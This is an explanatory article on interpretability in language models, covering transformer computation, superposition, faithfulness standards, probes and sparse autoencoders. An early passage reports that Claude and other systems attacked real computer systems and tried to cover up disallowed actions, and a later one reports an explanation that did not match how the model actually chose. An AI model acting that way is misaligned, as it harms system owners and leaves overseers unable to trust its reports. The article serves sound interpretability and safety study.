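# Interpretability as a Design Goal for Language Models, and How to Measure It

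## How a language model computes, and why its workings are hard to read

A large language model is a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict the next piece of a text. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) defines interpretability as methods that help people understand why a model produced a given output. The field exists because nobody writes the steps that a language model follows. Developers choose the layout of the network, the text it learns from and the rule by which training adjusts it, and the model's behaviour results from that process. They can print every number in the finished model and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

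Developers want to understand how a model works mostly for practical reasons. When a model does something harmful, its developer wants to find the cause, predict where the behaviour will recur, and correct it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes this kind of work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, after Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey adds that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less. The Anthropic team used to aim chiefly at a complete account of a network's mechanisms, but now puts more of its effort into research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. For any of these purposes, an explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it describes the computation that produced the behaviour, because a plausible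 account of some other computation would lead the developer to fix the wrong thing.

### One prompt through a transformer

Almost all of today's large language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. A good continuation of the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" is "are", not "is", because "keys" is plural, even though the last word, "cabinet", is singular.

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; suppose that here each word is one token. It looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers called an embedding. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). From then on, the model keeps one running list for each token position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the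 stream and adds to it, but no processing happens in the stream itself.

A model that made its prediction at this point could learn only which token tends to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give "Obama" after "Barack" as an example where this works well. It would not work for the sentence about the keys, because the model would have only "cabinet" to predict from.

Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. At the position of "cabinet", a head computes a score for every token so far, including "cabinet" itself, and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. It then mixes the residual streams of those positions in proportion to the shares, passes the mixture through a fixed table of weights, and adds the result to the stream at "cabinet". One head might give almost all the weight to "keys" and so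 copy over whatever numbers mark a plural subject. Separate sets of weights determine where a head reads from and what it copies, so researchers can study each on its own.

A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this layer as a bank of pattern detectors. Each hidden unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers in the stream by its own input weights, adds up the products, and puts the total through a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of output weights by the resulting value and adds the result to the stream. A neuron could become active when a plural subject precedes a singular noun, and make a plural verb more likely.

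So one layer amounts to a running sum, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out in essentially this form:

new stream = old stream + attention output + feed-forward output

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, repeats the pair 96 times. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream at "cabinet" and multiplies it by one more table of weights, the unembedding. This gives a logit, or score, for each token in the vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, the model raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each one and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If the logit of "are" is one higher than that of "is", then "are" is about 2.7 times as probable.

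Because the stream is a sum and the final table acts linearly, Ferrando and colleagues can split any logit into one contribution from each attention head, one from each feed-forward layer and one from the original embedding. Researchers often use this split to look for explanations, but it is exact only if the final rescaling is held fixed, and that rescaling depends on the whole stream. The split also counts only direct contributions. The head that copied the plural from "keys" may add almost nothing directly to the logit of "are" but feed the neuron that raises it.

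The numbers described so far are either weights or activations. The weights are the numbers in the embedding table, the tables inside the heads, and the input and output lists of the neurons. Training fixes them, so they are the same for every prompt, and they contain everything the model has learned. The activations are the contents of the residual stream, the attention shares and the values of the neurons. The model computes these afresh for each text, so they show what it did in the example of the keys and the cabinet.

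### Why training leaves the numbers unlabelled

During training, the computer compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and shifts the weights a little so that the average error falls. It does this over an enormous amount of text. The error does not depend on whether a person could name what any of the numbers stands for.

Suppose a model's residual stream stores "plural" in its first number and "past tense" in its second. We could rotate these two axes by 45 degrees, so that each number blends both properties, and rotate every table of weights that reads from or writes to the stream to match. Elhage and colleagues point out that this wouldn't change the model's behaviour. Both versions would make the same errors on every text, so training on error alone doesn't favour the version that keeps the properties separate. A researcher therefore has no particular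 reason to expect individual numbers in the stream to be meaningful.

A single neuron is more likely to be readable than a single entry of the stream, though this isn't guaranteed. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating its input can no longer be undone by rotating its output back. This makes each neuron a special direction, which a stream entry is not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic.

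Next-token prediction itself is part of the reason a neuron can have several meanings, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. Their example has four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token, and a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron comes on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly, but the rest of the time its prediction is split over three tokens, for an average error of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron comes on for both A and B, the prediction is always split between two tokens, and the average error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces this error, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

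The same researchers then trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons still came out mixed. They concluded that no change of architecture would give a language model whose neurons all have a single meaning. This is a serious obstacle to building a readable model, but the calculation applies only when neurons are scarce. If the model has a neuron for each of the four situations, the error drops to zero and mixing can't reduce it further. Language presumably contains far more distinctions than any layer has neurons, so the scarcity is realistic. The argument does not rule out readable units other than neurons, or training that counts something besides prediction error.

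### Three features in two dimensions

If single neurons mix meanings, it makes sense to look at combinations of them. Researchers in this field usually use "feature" to mean a direction in a model's activations that seems to stand for one thing. On this view, an activation is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

It is hard to define what counts as "one thing". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining features as properties that humans understand, but decided against it because a model might well rely on a property that nobody understands yet. They tentatively preferred to define a feature as a property for which a large enough network would reliably have a dedicated neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. A feature defined this way may not match any human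 concept.

A list of numbers has room for only as many perpendicular directions as it has numbers. Superposition means storing more features than that, along directions that overlap. It seems likely to happen in the residual stream, because a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By the middle of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

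*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show how features interfere when they share dimensions. Three features, which we can call "French", "dog" and "music", are stored in two numbers, with their directions 120 degrees apart. The network reads a feature back by multiplying the stored pair of numbers by that feature's direction, adding the products, and applying a ReLU. Any two of the directions have an overlap of −½, so a feature at full strength adds −½ to the reading of each of the others before the ReLU.

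| Features present, with strength | Stored pair | Readings before ReLU (French, dog, music) | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French 1, dog 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| French 1, dog 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the ReLU removes the negative traces and recovery is perfect, even though three features share two numbers. With two present, each weakens the other, and a strong "French" erases a faint "dog". With all three at full strength, the directions cancel. The stored pair is then the same as for a text with none of the three, so no computation in a later layer could distinguish the two texts.

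Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three independently appears in one text in a hundred, then only about one in a hundred of the texts that contain any of them contains two or more, and the scheme works perfectly on the rest. Elhage and colleagues saw small networks make this tradeoff when trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the networks kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they kept four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

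Overlap also complicates editing a model. If a text about a dog is stored with "dog" at full strength, adding the "French" direction lowers the reading for "dog" from 1 to 0.5, even though the editor didn't intend to change it. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) treats this as a direct consequence of features sharing dimensions, and adds that some sharing reflects real structure. In its illustration, five features sit in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors interfere with one another, as do heads and tails, but neither group interferes with the other. An analyst who treated all overlap as noise would lose the information about which features belong together.

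It is uncertain how far these findings carry over to large models. Researchers chose the features in the toy networks and could check their results against them, but nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model. Shi and colleagues also caution that a neuron with several meanings does not prove superposition. Rotating perfectly perpendicular features produces such neurons too, and they also appear in networks with spare capacity. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. The distinction matters because a rotation loses no information and can be undone by a researcher who finds the right axes, whereas some of the collisions in the table cannot be undone.

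### Reading a finished model, or building a readable one

One of two broad responses is to analyse the model after training, which gives a post-hoc explanation. These methods include ablation, which removes a part of the model to see what changes, and the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate overlapping features. They work on models that people already use, with no retraining. But many of them explain the model through an approximation, which may be wrong in just the place that matters. Removing or altering parts of the model itself gives firmer evidence, but Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that it yields many small local facts that are hard to assemble into an account of what the model is doing overall.

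The other response is to build or train the model so that the parts named in an explanation are parts it computes with. Such a model is interpretable by design. For example, OpenAI trained small language models with the great majority of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others and there are fewer connections to trace.

Gao and colleagues propose a test for telling the approaches apart. In a model that is interpretable by design, the readable components lie on the path of the computation, so changing one directly changes the output. The components must also be readable, meaning that a person can correctly name them, because every neuron in an ordinary transformer lies on the path too, including the one for citations and Korean, and this does not make the model easier to explain.

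For a long time, only simple models were interpretable by design. In a generalized additive model, a statistical method from the 1980s, the prediction is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, and each curve shows what its input contributes. But in a plain sum, the effect of one word cannot depend on another, as it must even to choose the right verb after "the keys to the cabinet". Some newer designs keep a set of named concepts and add a side channel that lets other information reach the output without passing through those concepts. Gao and colleagues still count these designs as interpretable by design, but concede that they give up some of the match between explanation and computation in return for capability. The size of that loss depends on how much of each prediction travels through the side channel.

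## What an explanation of behaviour would have to achieve

Explanations need checking, whether they come from a readable model or from later analysis, because a wrong explanation can look as good as a right one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that someone will reoffend, together with a reason for it. If the reason is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on reasoning that the model never used.

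People can't test faithfulness by rating how good an explanation seems. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who knew the model's reasoning well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't test faithfulness either. A system that supposedly highlights the words a model relied on could highlight random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights more and so make better decisions, although the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

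Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and each test rests on an assumption. Many tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Anyone can observe predictions, but different methods can lead to the same answer, much as two people can add up a column of figures in different orders. A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

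### Simulating a model

An older idea is to make the model itself transparent, so that it needs no separate explanation. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person could take its input and weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls this simulatability. A short decision tree meets this standard, but a language model with 8 billion weights does not, because it performs roughly 8 billion multiplications for each token, which would take a person about 250 years at one per second. Size matters more here than the type of model, since a linear model with thousands of inputs also fails and may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

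Lipton also describes a weaker standard, decomposability, which requires each input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. Even these meanings can be misleading. For example, in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and immune deficiency.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) sets a more recent and less demanding standard. It calls a function interpretable to a user if the user, reasoning in familiar terms from the same input, arrives at the same output, even without following the model's arithmetic. Interpretability in this sense is a matter of degree and depends on the user. Nobody can verify it by checking every possible input, because even a picture of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰,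 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens.

In practice, researchers test a sample. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 language models to answer questions and explain their answers. Other models then predicted how each of the 18 would answer a similar question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

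gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so their explanations carried information about how they decide. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

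A failure like this is good evidence that the stated principle did not determine the answer. Success is harder to interpret, because an explanation can help people predict a model's behaviour without describing how the model works.

### Rudin's case for simpler models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that developers should use interpretable models for such decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. A separate explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be equivalent to it, making the original unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which.

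An explanation can agree with a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them, as Rudin shows with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores. Because the simple model depended on race, ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS could produce much the same scores without using race. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that an explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's.

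COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. Rudin concludes from such cases, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats, that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate.

This case is strong for data that comes in meaningful columns, such as age and past crimes. It is much weaker for language, where nobody has a three-rule substitute for a model that writes and translates. Rudin's argument about perfect explanations shows only that a shorter explanation must leave something out. What remains may still be true, as a road map can be right about the roads without showing the houses. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that every explanation loses information, and conclude that researchers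 should grade faithfulness by degree instead of declaring methods faithful or unfaithful.

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) insists that a model that is supposed to be interpretable by design must pass the same tests as any other. For example, researchers often read a model's attention shares as a measure of how much each word mattered. The paper explains that the shares do show how the model weighted each position, but that earlier parts of the network may already have mixed information from different words. If a sentence contains both "keys" and "cabinet", a large share on "cabinet" could mean that the model is using information from "keys" stored at that position.

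### Five conditions

Gao and colleagues propose a test in which changing a readable component must change the output. This excludes explanations that are not part of the computation, but it does not check whether an explanation gets the size of the change right. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), from Guide Labs, the company behind the language model Steerling-8B, gives a more demanding definition. It treats a concept as a pair made up of a variable that the model computes with and a description that tells a person what the variable represents. It then sets five conditions for inherent interpretability.

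Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the logit for "Paris" is 4.0. An explanation divides this logit as follows.

| Part of the explanation | Contribution to the logit for "Paris" |
|---|---|
| "France" | 2.0 |
| "capital city" | 1.0 |
| Unexplained | 1.0 |
| Total | 4.0 |

**Nativeness** requires the variable behind "France" to be part of the computation that produces the logit. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, does not establish this, because it may detect "France" with perfect accuracy even if the model never uses that information.

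**Agreement** requires the explanation to predict what an intervention will do. The predicted and observed changes in the logit may differ by at most a tolerance, written ξ:

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

According to the table, removing "France" should lower the logit for "Paris" by 2.0. Suppose it actually falls by 1.2. The error is 0.8, so the explanation fails at a tolerance of 0.5. An error of this size could lead a user to expect the wrong answer. If "London" has a logit of 2.5 that the removal does not affect, the explanation implies that "Paris" will drop to 2.0 and the model will answer "London". But "Paris" drops only to 2.8 and remains the answer.

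Errors of this kind occur in real models. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the output of individual attention heads with the head's output on unrelated text. The logit of the correct token often fell by less than the head's direct contribution to it. In their illustration, a head contributes 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2 because later parts of the model make up the other 0.3. Even the final rescaling of the residual stream can compensate, because removing a head's contribution tends to shrink the stream, and the rescaling then enlarges what is left.

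So the figure of 2.0 for "France" might correctly describe what the concept added in the original run and still poorly predict what happens when the concept is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which describes the same compensation between whole attention layers, asks whether the responsible part is the one that acts in the intact model or the one that takes over when that part is removed. The agreement condition resolves this by requiring an explanation to predict the effects of interventions, which a developer needs to know in order to fix something. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs get exact agreement by placing their concepts after the last transformer layer, where the logit is a plain sum. If an editor changes one concept and holds the other terms fixed, nothing later in the model can compensate.

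**Validity** requires the intervention to put the model in a kind of state that its training covered. Otherwise, the observed change may be a reaction to an unfamiliar state. When Rushing and Nanda set one head's output to zero, the correct token's logit sometimes rose, even though the head had been raising it. Guide Labs trains its model on text with some tokens masked, so masking a word later is a familiar change. The definition also limits edits of concepts to values like those seen in training. In the "Paris" example, a developer would want to know that the removal was valid before blaming the explanation for the 0.8 error.

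**Interpretation** requires the description to be accurate. The variable called "France" must represent France, not, say, Europe or any country with a famous capital.

**Coverage** is the share of the prediction that the concepts account for. It must reach a chosen minimum, and the explanation must report the rest of the prediction. Here the concepts account for 3.0 of 4.0, so coverage is 0.75.

The simple division works because all the contributions are positive. If the two concepts added 5.0 and the unexplained part subtracted 1.0, the logit would still be 4.0, but coverage would be 1.25. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs use absolute sizes in their metric, which gives 5.0 / 6.0, or about 0.83. The metric also counts concepts the model learned without labels. If "capital city" were one of these, the score in the original example would still be 0.75, even though a person could interpret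 only half of the prediction.

### Right numbers under an incomplete label

In the Guide Labs definition, nativeness, agreement and validity make up causal faithfulness, which means the explanation is right about the variable and its effect on the output. Interpretation and coverage make up semantic faithfulness, which means the description fits the variable and the described part is large enough to be useful. An explanation can be causally faithful without being semantically faithful.

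Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Suppose it adds 0.8 to the logit of "he" in a match report, and removing it lowers the logit by exactly 0.8. The variable then contributes to the computation, and the 0.8 correctly predicts the effect of removing it. But a reader who sees "sports: 0.8" will conclude that the topic made "he" more likely, when the cause may be the gender information the label omits. An editor who turned the variable down to keep sport out of a text could also change the pronouns. To find the problem, someone would have to compare the variable's values on similar reports about men's and women's matches, because more measurements of the same logit would not reveal it.

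Descriptions written by another model can have the same weakness. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence may contain enough information to pick out one internal state and still be wrong about what that state does, much as a passport number identifies a person without describing them. They consider a check useful only if it is independent of the explanation and could prove the explanation wrong.

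### How much explanation is enough

The definition leaves the tolerance and the coverage threshold open, and sensible values depend on the decision at hand. An error of 0.5 is harmless if the top two tokens are 3 logits apart, but it can change the answer if they are 0.3 apart. Even high coverage may not be enough. If "France" adds 2.0 to the logits of both "Paris" and "Lyon", it accounts for half of the "Paris" logit but does not explain why the model preferred "Paris" to "Lyon".

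What an explanation has to achieve also depends on how much it is meant to explain. An explanation of one prediction only has to identify what mattered in that prompt and be checked there. An explanation of a behaviour has to hold across many prompts, not just on average. Rushing and Nanda found that compensation for the same head varied enormously from one token to the next, so a method could stay within its tolerance on average and still be badly wrong about many individual predictions. An explanation of a whole model would have to cover everything the model can do, including its responses to untried prompts.

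Explanations also differ in how much of the mechanism they describe. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) investigated why Google's model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code. When describing a function with parameters named "max" and "min", the model gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30. This is strong evidence that the names caused the mistake, and it would be enough for a programmer who wanted a correct answer. But the researchers say that their explanations concern behaviour and not internal computation, so a developer who wanted to repair the model would still not know which part to change.

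Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three levels of explanation from the neuroscientist David Marr to describe what is missing. In the earlier example of the keys and the cabinet, the computational level is the task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. The algorithmic level is the method, such as copying the plural over from "keys". The implementation level is how particular hardware carries out the arithmetic, which developers already know almost completely. Explanatory faithfulness belongs to the algorithmic level because it requires the steps to match as well as the result.

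The Guide Labs definition covers only part of that level. Madsen and colleagues describe it as a guarantee for specified questions, not a claim that a person can understand every neuron and attention head. A user of their model can ask which words in the prompt mattered, which concepts contributed to the output, and which training texts resemble it. That resemblance does not establish that the texts caused the output. The contribution of "France" to the logit is exact, but the layers that determine how active "France" is are still transformer layers with unlabelled neurons. A developer who wants to know why "France" became active has to look inside those layers, as with any other model.

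## Finding meaningful units inside a trained model

A researcher studying a transformer's unlabelled layers must first decide which units to analyze. Neurons may be poor units, even though the model computes with them, because one neuron responds to both citations and Korean. Researchers can instead analyze directions in the activations. They can look for a direction that matches a concept chosen in advance, or train a second network to identify candidate directions without specifying any concepts.

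### Probes

A probe finds a direction for a chosen concept. To look for the plural subject in "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher collects several thousand sentence openings and labels each subject as singular or plural. The researcher then runs the openings through the model and records the residual stream at the last token in some layer. The usual probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

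Here x is the recorded list of numbers, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until p is close to 1 for plural subjects and close to 0 for singular ones. The researcher then measures accuracy on new sentences.

As with the probe for "France", high accuracy does not show that the model uses the information. For example, the stream at the position of "keys" identifies the word, which determines how many letters it has. A probe may therefore learn to predict whether that number is even, although the verb does not depend on it.

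A control task measures how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising words. The researcher gives every word an arbitrary label, such as A for "keys" and B for "cabinet", and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The language model cannot have learned them, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. If a probe scores 95% at telling singular from plural but also 90% on the arbitrary labels, the 95% is weak evidence about how the model represents number. A control score of 60% would make it stronger evidence.

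Even a probe that passes this check may have found something the model ignores. Amnesic probing tests for use by removing the information. The researcher subtracts from each activation the part that lies along w:

x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

After this, the probe gives the same reading for every text. A new probe may still detect grammatical number along another direction, so the researcher removes that one too and repeats this until no such probe does better than guessing. The model then continues from the edited activations. If it still gives "are" a higher probability than "is", that result did not depend on the removed information at that point. If it no longer does, the information probably mattered, although the edit may have destroyed other information along the same directions. Removing an equal number of random directions shows roughly how much damage any edit of that size would do.

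The 2021 paper that introduced this test applied it to Google's language model BERT and found that how accurately a probe could read a property did not predict how much the model's predictions suffered when that property was removed. Measuring a probe's accuracy is therefore no substitute for intervening on the model. A probe also requires labelled examples, so it can find only properties that somebody thought to look for.

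### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that these directions are the features the model uses. In a standard version, the encoder turns an activation x into a longer list z, the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂, and training minimises a loss with two terms:

z = ReLU(E x + b)

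x̂ = D z + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. The first term of the loss, the reconstruction error, is the sum of the squared differences between x and its copy. The second is the sum of the entries of z times a chosen number λ, so the loss is lower when most entries are zero. Each entry of z is called a latent, and the matching column of D is the direction the latent adds to the copy. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 2,304 numbers in its stream at each token. Their dictionaries had 73,728 latents, and they aimed to have between 80 and 320 active at a time.

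The penalty on z makes the copy less accurate. Suppose an activation consists only of the "French" direction at full strength, and the dictionary contains that direction with a length of one. Setting the "French" latent to 1 gives a perfect copy, and with λ = 0.2 the loss is 0.2. Setting it to 0.9 gives an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a loss of 0.19, so training favours the worse copy. By the same arithmetic, if "French" is present at a strength of 0.08, the best setting for its latent is zero. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest latents (the TopK design). This avoids the shrinkage, but a weak feature's latent can still be set to zero if enough others are larger.

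Autoencoders have produced many latents that people can recognise. Bricken and colleagues, among others, found latents for DNA sequences and legal language in small transformers. In 2024, Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. Some latents responded to the same idea in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders had been trained only on text. Some responded both to instances of a thing and to abstract discussion of it, whereas few neurons in earlier models had appeared to match a single idea so clearly.

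Researchers usually summarise the accuracy of the copy as explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

One of the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma explained 85% of the variance in the model's activations. The remaining 15% could contain something important, because a direction along which activations vary little can still affect which of two tokens the model predicts.

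A good score does not guarantee that the dictionary is right. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active latents. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions (one matched 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%, which the researchers attribute to its hard limit on how many latents can be active in each sample.

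In real text, some features are far more common than others. When the researchers imitated this imbalance, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%. Nearly all of the recovered directions were common ones. This is worrying for anyone hoping to find a rare and dangerous behaviour this way, because leaving out a seldom active feature adds little to the autoencoder's average error.

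### Random networks and random dictionaries

Nobody has the true list of features for a real model, so researchers have often judged latents by whether they look meaningful. They automate this judgement by having one language model describe a latent and another use the description to predict where it is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether scores from this method depend on the model having learned anything. They took Pythia models, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the weights with random numbers of a similar size. They then trained autoencoders on both the original and the randomised models.

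For the largest model, the description scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word received fresh random numbers as its embedding. This suggests that randomised models score well because they still turn a word such as "keys" into much the same numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a latent that is active on "keys". The description "the word 'keys'" is then accurate about the latent but gives no evidence of a learned computation.

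Heap and colleagues were able to separate trained from randomised models with another measure, which calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if the latents there stood for more abstract things, while in randomised models it stayed low, with latents tied to one or a few tokens. The autoencoders therefore did pick up differences between trained and random networks that the usual scores did not show. Those scores separated the two better in the smaller models.

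Korznikov and colleagues ran a complementary test on a real language model, using an autoencoder that was partly random. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, so training could affect only when each latent was active. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so chance mostly determined what each latent responded to, though training could still change its threshold and decoder direction.

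| Test on Gemma-2-2B | Fully trained | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The last row comes from a test in which researchers move latent values from one token to another. A good edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people in Paris speak French. Random directions do surprisingly well on this test, and they match the trained ones at detecting concepts. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one is likely to correlate with almost any concept by chance.

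The scores in the paper's headline result are even closer, but the baseline is more generous. The decoder's directions start at random, and training may turn each of them as long as its cosine similarity to the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) These autoencoders scored 0.87 against the trained autoencoder's 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. This baseline can learn a good deal, because a limit of 0.8 allows a turn of about 37 degrees, enough to give a direction that started perpendicular to a real feature a similarity of 0.6 with it. The fully frozen versions in the table are a cleaner comparison, and the trained autoencoder clearly beats them on two of the three tests. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the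 tests rather than a verdict on autoencoders.

### Disagreement between training runs

If an autoencoder recovers the features a model uses, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired each latent in one autoencoder with one in the other and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 42% of their latents when trained on activations from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, but only 30% when trained on those from the much larger Llama 3 8B, where each autoencoder had 131,000 latents.

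More runs did not fix this. Across nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the other eight, and some of these had good descriptions. One run, for instance, had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in another run responded to fragments of words. Older designs with the penalty on z shared more latents across runs than TopK did. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up the activations but does not give a universal list of features.

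Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and estimated the chance that a latent similar to each one would appear in another run. The average was about 75%, though most latents appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. This average is not directly comparable with the 30% and 42%, because the researchers used a different model and dictionary and compared only decoder directions.

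Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones. To allow for this, the researchers compared removing stable latents with removing four times as many unstable ones. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents mostly concerned surface details of text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of those for stable latents.

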